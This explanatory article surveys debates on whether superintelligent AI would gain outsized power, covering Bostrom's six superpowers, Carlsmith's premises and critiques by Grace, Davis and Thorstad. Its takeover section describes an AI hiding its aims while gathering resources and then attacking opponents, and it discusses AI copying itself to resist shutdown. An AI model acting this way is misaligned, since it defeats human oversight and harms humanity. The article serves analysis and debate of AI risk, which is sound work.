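# Would superintelligent AI acquire outsized power, and through which channels?

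## What do superintelligence, power and cognitive labour mean?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical mind that would greatly outperform humans at almost every sort of thinking people care about. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its usual definition in a 2014 book, and has long argued that such a mind could become very powerful. *Superintelligence*, an earlier short essay (Bostrom, 2009), attributes humanity's dominant position on Earth to its brains rather than its muscles or teeth. By the same reasoning, machines with much better minds might gain a far stronger position than they started with.

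Katja Grace, a researcher at the group AI Impacts, has proposed a narrower account of how this would happen, in which AI would add an enormous supply of new thinking to the world, much of it belonging to new kinds of actors. Critics dispute both ideas, and some of the disagreement arises because people use "power" to mean several different things.

### Superintelligence and its three forms

Bostrom defines superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The definition concerns only performance, so a system could qualify whether or not it had feelings or worked like a brain. It is demanding because it is so broad. A program that beats every human at chess may be useless at everything else. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) uses the term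 for a system that equals or exceeds human intelligence in a wide variety of cognitive tasks.

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, each a different way for a mind to be better than a human one. *Superintelligence 5* (2014), a reading-group guide to his chapter on them, compares them to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, and baking better cakes.

A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, only much faster. Everitt and colleagues cite Bostrom's suggestion that an AI might think up to a million times faster than a person. At that rate, it would do about 2,700 years of human thinking in a day. They also report computer scientist Toby Walsh's objection that speed has limits, since a dog that thinks faster and faster will still never beat a decent human at chess.

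A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many general domains, far exceeds that of any existing system. It does best on work that divides into parts. It helps less with a task like finding one fact on the internet, where ten people are only a little faster than one, whereas one person running at ten times normal speed would be ten times faster. Large companies are a weak version of the collective form, and they show that it can be slow to make decisions as a whole. A shop assistant can react to a shoplifter at once, but the company's decisions about theft were made months or years earlier, when its procedures were written.

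A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all. The usual comparison is between humans and other animals, such as chimpanzees, which could not do algebra even with more time.

Each form of superintelligence would be good at different things at first, but Bostrom expects that any of them could eventually produce the others. For instance, a very fast mind could do the research needed to design a qualitatively better one. Rapid growth in capability caused by AI systems improving AI in this way is called an *intelligence explosion*.

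The strongest AI systems of late 2026 do expert work in some fields but fall short of the definition of superintelligence in others. The philosopher Adam Bales noted in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024) that AI was already far better than people at various games, predicting protein structures, and producing good images and text quickly. Superintelligence would have a comparable lead in virtually every domain.

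### Three things people call power

The most common definition of power in this literature comes from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he defines it roughly as whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives. Money is the clearest example, since a hospital, a smuggler and a poet can all use it. Allies, computers, weapons and legal authority also count. A perfect memory for birdsong mostly does not, because it serves few goals. Bales adopts the same definition and adds control of general-purpose technologies, such as computing and energy generation.

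*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) formalises the concept of power and concludes that an agent's options cannot always be ranked by power without knowing what the agent ultimately wants. For example, whether a billion dollars or a seat on a supreme court would give someone more power depends on what they hope to change. Tarsney finds that the concept is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. It is therefore safest to use "power" for large differences and to distrust fine comparisons.

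Even with an agreed definition, three different things go under the name.

*Power over nature* is the ability to make the physical world go as one wishes. Carlsmith cites Tokyo, the Large Hadron Collider and the Bingham Canyon Mine, an enormous open pit in Utah, as examples of what humans have done with it.

*Power relative to others* is an actor's share of control over events. If every farm in a country buys the same new harvester, they all gain power over nature, but none gains power relative to the others. The dispute about AI concerns *outsized power*, which is a share of control far larger than an actor's numbers or starting resources would suggest. A hundred people of ordinary means would have outsized power if they came to direct a tenth of a national economy.

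*Control of the whole future* means determining how civilisation as a whole develops. Bostrom has two terms for this extreme. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to permit complete world domination. A *singleton* is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which could be an AI system or a world government.

An argument can establish one of these without establishing the others. Tokyo and the collider are good evidence that intelligence, with a great deal of accumulated culture behind it, gives a species power over nature. They are much weaker evidence that the most intelligent of several intelligent parties will gain most of the power, and even weaker evidence that it will gain all of it.

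### Cognitive labour, and who directs it

Cognitive labour is useful thinking, whoever or whatever does it. Examples include planning a route, negotiating a price, designing a bridge and working out why a machine has stopped. Grace (2026), in *AI: cognitive labor glut + new guys*, treats it as a resource that people use for everything from getting round a coffee table to carrying out a corporate takeover, and that until recently came almost entirely from human brains.

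A person's thinking comes with goals that it serves, but software can do the thinking without having the goals. This is why it is useful to distinguish an AI *tool* from an AI *agent*. A traveller planning a trip to New York could use either. With a tool, the traveller asks for flights under $400, reads the list, picks one, asks which hotels are near the conference and books a room. The tool does much of the thinking, but the traveller decides what to ask and when. With an agent, the traveller asks it to get them to New York by Tuesday for under $1,000. The agent compares flights, buys a ticket, sees on Monday that the airline has cancelled the flight, and rebooks through Boston without being told to check.

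Much of the cognitive labour is the same in both cases. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, describes the agent as taking over the step of looking at an objective and deciding what to do about it. So a system that writes a superb business plan on request is still not an agent in Carlsmith's sense. To be one, it would have to produce the plan and act on it in pursuit of a goal.

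Some systems are hard to classify as goal-directed or not. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) counts a chess program as goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, and says a plain classifier, which learns to label what it observes, has no such preference. But the classifier does have a preference if its designers make it give one label double weight. Carlsmith's test is whether a system plans using a model of the world, which includes the Go program AlphaGo and excludes thermostats.

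AlphaGo also shows that an agent need not seek power. It models only the game of Go, so it lacks what Carlsmith calls *strategic awareness*, a model of the world good enough to predict, for example, what would happen if the system had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off.

An agent also doesn't need an agenda of its own. A system may plan skilfully towards a goal someone has given it and have no goal at all once the job is done. The new actors in Grace's account, which the 2026 essay calls "guys", are more independent because they have their own interests and act in the world to further them. Some of the systems that companies now sell as agents may be closer to the travel assistant.

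### Two claims

With these terms in place, the two ideas at the start become fairly exact.

1. **The claim about power.** Superintelligent AI would acquire outsized power.
2. **The claim about the channel.** The main way this would happen is through a great quantity of new cognitive labour, much of it under the direction of new agents.

A *channel* here is a way that capability turns into power, such as earning money, persuading people, breaking into computers, inventing things or receiving authority from those who have it.

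The claim about the channel could be false even if the claim about power is true. Suppose a single system had one idea that no human would have had, and that idea led to a weapon with no effective defence against it. Whoever controlled the weapon would have outsized power, but the quantity of thinking in the world would have had little to do with it. Or suppose governments, out of trust or convenience, gave an AI system legal authority over their budgets. Its power would come from that legal authority, however much thinking it did.

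A large increase in cognitive labour does not by itself establish the claim about power either. If everyone received an equal share, people could become far more capable without anyone pulling ahead. Grace thinks a vast amount of new cognitive labour would, on its own, be "actively great". The worry in the 2026 essay is that this labour will go mostly to new agents whose values do not favour a long and flourishing human future.

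The claim about power also has gaps. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, a wiki page that sets out a common case for AI as a threat to human survival, includes a version of the claim as a premise. In one variant, a system quickly takes control through very powerful technology or an intelligence explosion. In the other, AI systems gradually gather resources because greater intelligence makes resources easier to get. The page then objects that many things besides intelligence help in gaining power, that AI systems may not have those things in abundance, and that nobody has shown why an advantage in intelligence must eventually outweigh them. It also raises the question of how much *headroom* there is, meaning the gap between the best human performance at a task and the best possible. Noughts and crosses has no headroom, because a careful child can already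 force a draw against any opponent.

However, AI could acquire outsized power well before it becomes superintelligent. Carlsmith's argument requires only systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power today, such as scientific research, hacking, political strategy or persuasion. Bostrom gives a similar list of six "superpowers". A system could excel at two or three of these and still be bad at other cognitive tasks, such as writing novels.

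### Whose power, and whose loss?

"AI gains power" can mean that AI systems hold the power or that the people who own and direct them do. If a trading system earns a billion dollars for an investment fund, the fund's managers gain power as long as they can withdraw the money and switch the system off. But if the system controls the accounts and nobody can in practice take them back, the system holds the power, regardless of who legally owns the accounts. *Extreme power concentration*, from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, is about power held by people. It describes how a small number of people could use a huge AI workforce to seize control of existing institutions, or grow so rich that the institutions no longer mattered. Most of humanity might then lose influence even if no AI system disobeyed an instruction.

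Bales sets that case aside and looks at power held by AI systems. Even there, AI systems gaining power does not by itself imply that humans lose it. The inference seems sound only because "power" shifts between two meanings. *Power-to* is the capacity to do a broad range of things, and one party can gain it while others gain too. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes rich, and the patients can do more with their lives. *Power-over* is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not. One side's gain in power-over can be the other's loss, but it need not be, since a basketball coach may direct a team with its consent and for its benefit. The standard argument that AI systems would seek power is about power-to, so a further argument is needed to connect it to human loss.

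Bales describes three forms the loss could take. *Domination* is being under another's illegitimate power. *Incapacitation* is losing the means to build a decent life, such as food, shelter and social ties. *Disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over the shape of civilisation. These can occur separately. If humans kept most of the Earth's resources and lived well on them while AI systems ran the rest of the Milky Way, nobody would have to be incapacitated, but humanity would have no say in most of what happened.

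The missing connection could take several forms. AI systems might take resources that people need, or remake the world in ways that suit people badly. They might also seek power over people directly, to use their labour or to stop them interfering. Bales sees a difficulty with this last route, because weak systems could not control people, and very strong ones might have no use for human labour and nothing to fear from human anger. AI systems may therefore have a motive to seek such power only at some middle level of ability, and there may be no such level. Trade might also serve an AI system better than force, as it often does between nations.

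A system's reasons to take things from people depend largely on how far its goals reach. A system that wants to make as much money as possible, for ever, has reasons that a system asked for advice on one share purchase in the next minute lacks. Bales concludes that the most radical human losses follow only if AI systems become extremely powerful, and finds the existing arguments that they will speculative. Bales mostly assumes AI empowerment, so the paper is not evidence that AI systems would gain power. It does show how much remains to be argued even if they would.

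### Power-intelligence

General intelligence may be the wrong thing to measure when asking who gains power among many actors. Everitt and colleagues take the opposite view. They use Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and say that it "measures what matters for control". They expect that when two agents with conflicting goals share an environment, the more intelligent one will typically win.

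*Defining dangerous AI* (2025), an article in *AI and Ethics*, objects that the usual concept of AGI leaves out other agents. A system's abilities and behaviour may change when it has to deal with rivals, partners and authorities. The article offers a simple formal model of *power-intelligence*, an agent's capacity to exert influence across a class of broadly similar environments that contain other agents. It then examines how agents in these environments compete, depend on one another or complement one another's abilities. On this account, an AI is *dangerous* if it has high power-intelligence and its relations with others might give it an incentive to harm them.

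The proposal also considers social position, which a list of cognitive skills omits. A bank or a government may find it easy to shut out a system that proves theorems brilliantly. If a system can get others to fill its gaps, it may do well even when those gaps are obvious. *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, an essay with a similar theme, gives the example of an AI that is bad at physically solving a Rubik's Cube and pays or persuades a human to do it.

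Influence is built into the measure, so the claim that an AI with more power-intelligence can exert more influence is true by definition, not a discovery about AI. It is still an open question whether improving the abilities that developers are actually working on, such as programming and mathematics, also increases power-intelligence.

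## How do Bostrom and others argue that superior intelligence leads to power?

Bostrom sets out the fullest version of the argument in chapter 6 of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The chapter is about what a superintelligence could do, and the next one is about what it would want. Together, the steps are roughly these:

1. Humans dominate the Earth mainly because their brains have a slightly wider set of abilities than those of other animals. These abilities let people pass on culture efficiently, so knowledge and technology build up over the generations.
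2. Technology is still far from its physical limits.
3. A mind much more intelligent than a human one could build up knowledge and invent technology much faster than people do, and could plan better.
4. It could therefore become extremely powerful.
5. If it had no rivals of similar ability, and nobody had prepared effective safeguards, it could probably rearrange the world to suit its goals.
6. For a wide range of goals, it would have reasons to do so.

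Steps 1 to 4 are mostly about power over nature, while step 5 is about power over other agents. Bostrom thinks an agent without opponents needs surprisingly little ability to gain power over nature. In his view, even present-day humanity could eventually settle much of the reachable universe if it were united, patient and careful about catastrophic risks. If an agent has opponents, its abilities matter only relative to theirs.

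### Six superpowers

Bostrom points out that even if researchers somehow established that an AI had an IQ of 6,455, they would still have no idea what it could do, including whether it could beat its opponents. He therefore lists six tasks that matter for gaining power, and says that a system has a *superpower* if it is good enough at any one of them.

| Superpower | Skills involved | How it could bring power |
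|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Programming AI, research on improving minds | The system makes itself more capable |
| Strategising | Planning, forecasting, setting priorities | It reaches distant goals despite intelligent opposition |
| Social manipulation | Understanding people, persuasion | It wins human helpers and influences governments |
| Hacking | Finding and exploiting flaws in software | It takes over computers, money or infrastructure |
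| Technology research | Designing and modelling new technology | It creates weapons or surveillance systems |
| Economic productivity | Any thinking that earns money | It buys hardware, services and influence |

*Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, explains that to be "good enough" at these tasks, a system must substantially exceed the ability of the rest of civilisation combined. The standard is this high because the tasks are largely contests. An AI that finds more software flaws than any human expert will gain little if thousands of security engineers with good tools find and repair the flaws first. An AI that does as much research as a large university adds to the world's technology without pulling ahead of it.

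As a result, only one agent can have a particular superpower at any time. If ten companies own equally good AI hackers, none of those systems has the hacking superpower. The definition also makes part of the argument true almost automatically. An AI that could out-research everyone else combined would obviously be powerful, but it is much less obvious that any AI will get that far ahead.

Bostrom thinks one superpower might be enough, mainly because an AI could use it to get the others. An AI that excelled at improving AI could give itself the social or strategic skills it lacked. An excellent strategist might get human researchers to choose it as the system to improve. A very productive AI could buy more computers and hire people to improve it.

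However, other people may not allow these conversions. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 8*, one reader worried that a trading AI might earn trillions of dollars and spend them on more powerful AI. Another replied that the world would close its stock markets before letting one trader become that dominant.

A system may also need broad abilities to have even one superpower. An AI that designed new machines would have to interpret vague requests, deal with breakdowns and obtain materials. Bostrom leaves open whether an AI could have some superpowers for long without gaining the rest.

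### The takeover scenario

Bostrom then describes how a superintelligence that wanted to control the world might do it. The scenario has four phases.

- **Before the critical point.** Researchers build a "seed AI", which can improve itself but at first relies on its programmers for most of the work.
- **Self-improvement.** The AI becomes better at designing AI than they are, and an intelligence explosion follows. By the end of it the system has all six superpowers.
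- **Secret preparation.** The AI makes a long-term plan, hides its abilities and aims, and gathers resources by earning, persuading or hacking.
- **Open action.** Once it is strong enough, it stops hiding. It may attack anyone who could oppose it. If nobody can, it may simply start building on a huge scale and destroy what people need to live.

He offers the details only as illustrations, because he expects that a superintelligence would probably think of a better plan than any human could, and would not choose one that people today can see would fail. Finding a hole in one scenario therefore does little to refute the argument. The scenario is also not much evidence for the argument, since it assumes from the start that the system has the important abilities and no peers, that its self-improvement succeeds, and that its programmers fail to notice what it is doing.

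### Does the argument assume omnipotence?

In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), a review of Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis complains that Bostrom assumes great intelligence brings "virtual omnipotence". As Davis describes Bostrom's scenario, the AI quickly acquires unprecedented technical and social skills and easily defeats eight billion people who do not want to be enslaved. Davis finds the same assumption in Bostrom's hopes for a good superintelligence, which would nearly eliminate the danger from asteroids and supervolcanoes and, once in charge, end war.

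Davis also denies that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power, and suggests that an AI might be to humans as an elephant is to a mouse. As precautions, people could also use conventional, well-understood programs to run power grids and control nuclear weapons, and builders could give every AI an off switch that it cannot reach.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published Rob Bensinger's reply, *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. Bensinger points out that Bostrom never claims a superintelligent AI would be omnipotent, and that his argument does not require it. Humans have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees even though humans cannot do many things.

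They also disagree about speed. Davis thinks running faster only saves time, because a slower machine could do the same things eventually. MIRI replies that saving time is exactly the advantage to worry about. At the million-fold speed mentioned earlier, a machine could do about 250,000 years of thinking in three months. For comparison, someone who travelled a thousand years into the past with all the modern knowledge and technology they wanted could conceivably become dominant there.

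The reply is right about omnipotence, but it does not settle how large an advantage an AI would have. The time traveller arrives with working machines, whereas an AI that had only thought a lot would still have to build and test them. MIRI's reply concedes part of this. If a discovery needs a huge particle accelerator, building one may take longer than the thinking, and the AI would be easier to monitor and regulate in the meantime.

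Most public disagreement about AI and human survival is of this kind. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down arguments that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast. Optimists and pessimists about existential risk differed mainly about causes and forecasts, and rarely about present facts. For instance, the AI researcher Yann LeCun, an optimist, argued that breakthroughs would spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. He also expected people's own AI assistants to block attempts at persuasion by other AI systems, much as a spam filter blocks emails.

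### A version without a sudden leap

Carlsmith's argument does not depend on an intelligence explosion or on a single winner. It has six premises about the years up to 2070, each of which assumes the ones before it:

1. Developers will be able to build AI systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand how having power would affect those plans.
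2. They will have strong incentives to build and use such systems.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that sometimes would but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in unintended ways, and together do more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. This will grow until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power.
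6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith put the probability of all six at about 5% in 2021 and raised it to more than 10% in 2022. He describes these figures as subjective and unstable.

Carlsmith's premise 5 moves from an AI seeking power to an AI having it, a step he does not treat as automatic. A laboratory that notices its AI opening a Bitcoin wallet can shut the system down, but an AI that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers is much harder to remove. Even an AI that is very good at hacking faces the defences of its time, which may include other AI systems, and new technology may need laboratories and factories that are hard to hide. An AI that outperforms the best individual humans at a task may still not outperform large groups of people with the latest tools.

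Carlsmith thinks early failures might warn people in time to prevent a catastrophe, but he gives several reasons not to count on it. Training an AI not to lie may only teach it to avoid lies that people detect. More capable systems will be better at predicting which attempts at gaining power would fail, so they may give fewer warnings. And some developers may carry on despite the warnings, as many countries did for decades after scientists had explained the greenhouse effect.

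Grace's outline of the case for AI risk has a rapid branch, like Bostrom's scenario, and a gradual branch, in which greater intelligence slowly brings AI systems more resources.

A rapid takeover does not always require an enormous lead in intelligence. AI Impacts notes that it could also happen if some very destructive technology were within reach of minds only slightly better than human ones. But Grace finds a rapid takeover unlikely at first sight, because nothing has ever done this before.

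AI systems may not need to be individually brilliant to gain power. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe two other ways they could gain it. Software is easy to copy, so AI systems could become very numerous and act together. People might also hand over power because the systems are useful, as when an army lets AI control its drones. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts both AI systems that can outsmart humans and a total amount of AI thinking far greater than humanity's.

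### Why would an AI want power?

*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) finds it plausible that a sufficiently intelligent system could dominate humanity "if it wanted to". The usual reason to think it would want to is *instrumental convergence*, the idea that certain intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. Bostrom's list of such goals includes staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, thinking better, developing technology and acquiring resources. For example, Bales and colleagues imagine an AI whose only aim is to prove theorems. Money would help it do so by paying for research assistants or computers.

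An OpenAI experiment produced a simple version of this behaviour. Carlsmith recounts that the company trained two teams of AI systems to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders learned to wall themselves in with blocks, the seekers learned to get in with a ramp, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramp away before the seekers could reach it. So a system can learn to control resources without being directly rewarded for it. But the simulated world was very simple, and taking the ramp broke no rules.

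Not every AI with a bad goal will seek power. Carlsmith imagines a system that is meant to supply electricity to two towns but, in certain storms, supplies only one. People in the other town could suffer badly, yet the system does not try to get more computing power or stop engineers from correcting it.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that supporters of instrumental convergence often move too quickly between three claims: that power is useful for many goals, that many intelligent agents will therefore pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control. Only the last claim supports a forecast of catastrophe, and it is much stronger than the others. Thorstad would find money useful for many purposes but would not rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare, fairness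 and the rule of law also matter. An AI with several values might refrain from seizing power for similar reasons.

To support the claim that AI might have such values, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine itself as a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. This is some evidence that language models don't interpret instructions with the foolish literalness of the AIs in older examples, but it is weak evidence about what a much more capable agent would do, since the model only had to describe good behaviour. MIRI's reply to Davis points out that an AI could understand human morality without adopting it, just as a person can understand a stranger's motives without sharing them.

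Grace has a different objection, which applies even to an AI with no scruples. Taking over the universe would help with almost any goal if it took no effort or resources, but it takes an extreme amount of both. Someone who wants a good romance will do better by dating than by seeking that power. Grace thinks almost every human goal is likewise better pursued directly, and that nobody has shown that takeover would be easy enough for AI to be an exception.

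The usual reply is that taking control requires less effort as capability rises. Carlsmith observes that most people do not try to start a billion-dollar company, because the effort is too great for the likely return, but would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. If a superintelligence could take control that easily, it might do so even for modest goals.

Whether an AI would try to seize control depends on its alternatives as well as on what the attempt would require. Suppose an AI can achieve 95% of what it wants by ordinary means. Seizing control would get it everything, but if the attempt failed, people would switch it off and it would get nothing. Seizing control is then the better choice only if the chance of success is above 95%. But suppose the AI wants to make as much money as possible, for ever, and ordinary business would bring in only 1% of what it could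 make by running the world. Then a 2% chance of success is enough to make seizing control the better choice.

Greater capability makes a takeover more likely to succeed, but it also makes ordinary means work better. If an AI has a goal it can more or less complete, it may soon achieve so much by ordinary means that taking control would add little. Davis retells an old example in which an AI tries to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and uses up the Earth and then the galaxy for computing power. But the mathematician Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, another famous conjecture, in the 1990s after several years of ordinary work. The reply to Grace is therefore much stronger for open-ended goals, such as endless profit, than for goals that can be completed.

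### The gradual branch

An AI that wants power may still be unable to accumulate it because, as Grace notes, greater intelligence does not necessarily outweigh a larger starting share of resources.

A simple model makes clear what it would take to catch up. Suppose that the resources of AI systems, A, and those of humans, H, grow at steady, continuously compounded rates gA and gH. After t years, the ratio between them is:

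A(t) / H(t) = [A(0) / H(0)] × e^((gA − gH)t)

If AI systems start with 0.1% of all resources, the ratio of AI to human resources is 1 to 999. The two are equal when e^((gA − gH)t) equals 999, where gA and gH are the annual growth rates of AI and human resources. This takes about 6.9 / (gA − gH) years. If AI resources grow at 13% a year and human resources at 3%, it takes about 69 years. If the growth rates differ by 100 percentage points, it takes about 7.

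A small starting share gives only weak protection in this model. If AI systems started with a tenth as much, they would need 23 more years at the 10-point difference in growth rates. The size of that difference matters much more, since at 1 point the wait would be almost 700 years.

Intelligence may raise an AI's growth rate, but so do legal rights, trust and access to markets. An AI that cannot own anything has no wealth to reinvest, however intelligent it is. Grace thinks AI systems may well earn no wages, because they do not need pay to motivate them, and that the proceeds of their work may go to their human owners, in which case the growing share would belong to those owners.

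The AI also has to keep and reinvest what it earns. Suppose its resources could grow at 13%, but it keeps only half of the return. Its resources then grow at 6.5%, and reaching parity takes almost 200 years instead of 69. If it keeps less than about 23%, its resources grow more slowly than those of humans, and its share shrinks.

Human growth might speed up as well. AI Impacts argues that the right comparison is with people who have the latest technology, including AI. If human investors can use equally good systems, much of the difference in growth may disappear.

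The model also treats all AI systems as one group, although they might compete with each other. Competition would make it harder for any one of them to take control, but it would not necessarily help humans. Carlsmith notes that chimpanzees have very little power even though no single person or institution rules the world.

Companies are a partial test of the gradual branch, because they already pursue goals that differ from those of humanity as a whole, achieve things no individual could, and gather resources. Grace points out that the same argument seems to imply that companies will take control of the future from everyone else, yet few people regard them as a threat to human survival. Carlsmith answers that human abilities limit companies and human values guide them, which would not be true of organisations made up entirely of AI. But as Grace says, the argument then needs these differences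 as premises, because superior ability and a desire for resources are not enough by themselves.

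## Does intelligence explain the power of humans over animals, and of some humans over others?

Bostrom's argument starts from the power that humans already have over other animals. Gorillas are far stronger than people, but their survival depends mostly on what people decide, and the usual explanation is that people are cleverer. If that is right, machines much cleverer than people might have similar power over humans. AI Impacts' *Will malign AI agents control the future?* treats this as a separate argument for AI risk and rates it as somewhat suggestive but not valid as stated, because intelligence does not seem to correlate with dominance among animals in general.

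### Elephants, mice and earlier brains

Humans and gorillas are only one pair of species, and other pairs don't all show the same pattern. Elephants have much larger brains than mice but do not rule them. Grace likewise notes that elephants have not defeated gnats in any sense.

Davis also objects to Bostrom's use of brain evolution. Bostrom says that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans a spectacular gain in power. Davis replies that a much larger increase came before humans appeared and had no such effect. If power rose steadily with brainpower, that earlier increase should have made animals much more powerful too.

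Both sides of this dispute need a way to compare intelligence across species, and Davis himself says nobody has a useful one. Brain size is a poor substitute. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that ravens, whose brains are far smaller than a chimpanzee's, did about as well as great apes on a wide range of tests. So we can't use brain size to work out how much cleverer an elephant is than a mouse.

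The animal evidence would also fit a threshold, where extra intelligence brings a species little power until its members can build on what earlier generations learned, and a great deal after that. Elephants and mice may both be below this threshold, and the long growth of brains before humans may have been progress towards it. Bostrom's claim about humans could then still be true, but it would remain unclear whether intelligence further beyond the threshold brings another jump in power.

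MIRI replied to Davis that the gap between AI and humans could be far larger than the gap between elephants and mice, and different in kind. Signals in a machine can travel at close to the speed of light, more than a million times faster than signals in nerves, and transistors switch more than a million times faster than neurons fire. Elephants have no comparable advantage over mice. Evolution would have had great difficulty producing such a mind, so we can infer little from its absence in nature about whether engineers could build one.

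This is a good answer to the elephant example, but it also weakens the gorilla example. If the advantages of AI are unlike any difference between animals, then the relation between humans and gorillas is a poor guide to what those advantages would bring. The gorilla example shows that a species can gain enormous power over stronger animals through differences in their minds, but not how much extra power a given amount of extra intelligence brings.

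### What small children can do that apes cannot

Many researchers think the important difference between humans and other apes is *cumulative culture*. People copy useful techniques from each other, often without understanding why they work, and occasionally improve them, so the next generation starts from the improved version. After enough generations, a group has boats, medicines and ways of preparing food that none of its members could have invented alone. Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* gives the best-known account of this process. On this view, the members of a species need to be good at learning from each other to develop such techniques, but they don't need to be brilliant.

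The main rival view is that brains grew because individuals had to outwit each other. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* describes both this competition and cultural learning as possible runaway processes that could explain why human brains roughly tripled in size over the last few million years.

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007) tested whether humans are better than apes at thinking in general or mainly at learning from others. Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who could talk but had not been to school. The physical tasks involved space, quantities and causes, such as keeping track of a hidden reward when its container moved. The social tasks involved communication, understanding what others see or intend, and learning by watching.

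The children did far better than the chimpanzees and orangutans on the social tasks, but on the physical tasks they beat only the orangutans and did no better than the chimpanzees. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have beaten both apes on both kinds of task.

| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
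| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning a solution by watching | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Using a stick to get a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |

The largest gap was in learning by watching, the skill that cumulative culture depends on most. Chimpanzees did much better than children on the task with the stick.

Humans designed and ran the tests, which may have favoured the children, although Herrmann and colleagues found the apes bolder than the children with new people and objects. The children also did better at some physical tasks that required them to work out a cause before acting, so Herrmann and colleagues accept that the human speciality may be understanding hidden causes in general, of which other people's thoughts are one example. Since the children were toddlers and the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, the experiment does not rule out that human physical reasoning develops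 later.

Culture and individual intelligence may also be hard to separate. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared two species of orangutan living in similar zoo conditions. Sumatran orangutans, which are more sociable in the wild, were better at solving problems on their own than the more solitary Bornean ones. This fits the idea that animals with more chances to learn from others also evolve to be cleverer individually. So intelligence could still matter even if culture explains much of human power.

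### The genius in the Stone Age

Grace illustrates the importance of culture with two imaginary people: Alice, a genius living in the Stone Age, and Bob, a person of average intelligence in twenty-first-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order furniture, electronics, and drinks from across the oceans. Bob's comforts took a great deal of intelligence to produce, almost all of it other people's. He also has better ways of cooperating with strangers, such as banks and instant messages, whereas Alice might attend an occasional meeting of several tribes.

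In the discussion below *Superintelligence 8*, one reader objected that Stone Age people were already far more successful than chimpanzees, since they had spread all over the planet. Another answered that they did so with stone tools, clothing and fire. Those are products of culture too, although someone had to be clever enough to invent them.

Grace uses the example of Alice to question the common assumption that a single AI somewhat cleverer than any human would soon have somewhat better technology than humanity. Individuals do not produce technology on that scale. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. An AI twice as clever as von Neumann might contribute a lot to a project like this, but it would still be doing one contributor's share of the work.

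However, an AI would not start where Alice did, because it could read much of what humanity has written, far more than any person could in a lifetime. A new surgeon needs years of training even if thousands of surgeons already know how to operate, but once an AI system has learned something, its developers can copy the system onto as many computers as they can afford. If humans became powerful because they were better than other apes at storing and sharing knowledge, then minds that are better still could become very powerful. Grace's best guess is that AI systems would easily beat humans at using the common stock of knowledge and at coordinating, which might put them in a stronger position than their individual intelligence suggests.

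But people also benefit from what others know without reading it. They pick up habits by working alongside each other, and a factory's owner profits from the knowledge of the engineers who designed it without learning any of it. How much people can do with their society's knowledge also depends on whether anyone employs them, listens to them or lets them own things. For example, an AI could know everything in a medical library and still not be allowed to treat patients.

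Culture also undermines the comparison with gorillas because people can use much of what AI systems discover. Gorillas gained nothing from human discoveries because they could not learn about them or buy the results. Grace expects moderately superhuman systems to add to the stock of knowledge that everyone draws on, much as households sell their labour rather than try to build private civilisations. AI Impacts notes that people do not generally lose power by owning software far better than they are at something. Cumulative culture is therefore a strong reason to expect AI to increase power over nature, but whether AI systems also gain power relative to people depends on who can use the new knowledge, and on what terms.

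### Do cleverer people end up with more power?

Comparisons among people avoid some of these problems because everyone in a modern society can draw on roughly the same culture. Intelligence helps people get ahead, but it leaves much of the variation in their success unexplained.

Grace cites a rough estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn between $6,000 and $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. About one person in 44 scores that high. That much extra income would not make anyone a major political force.

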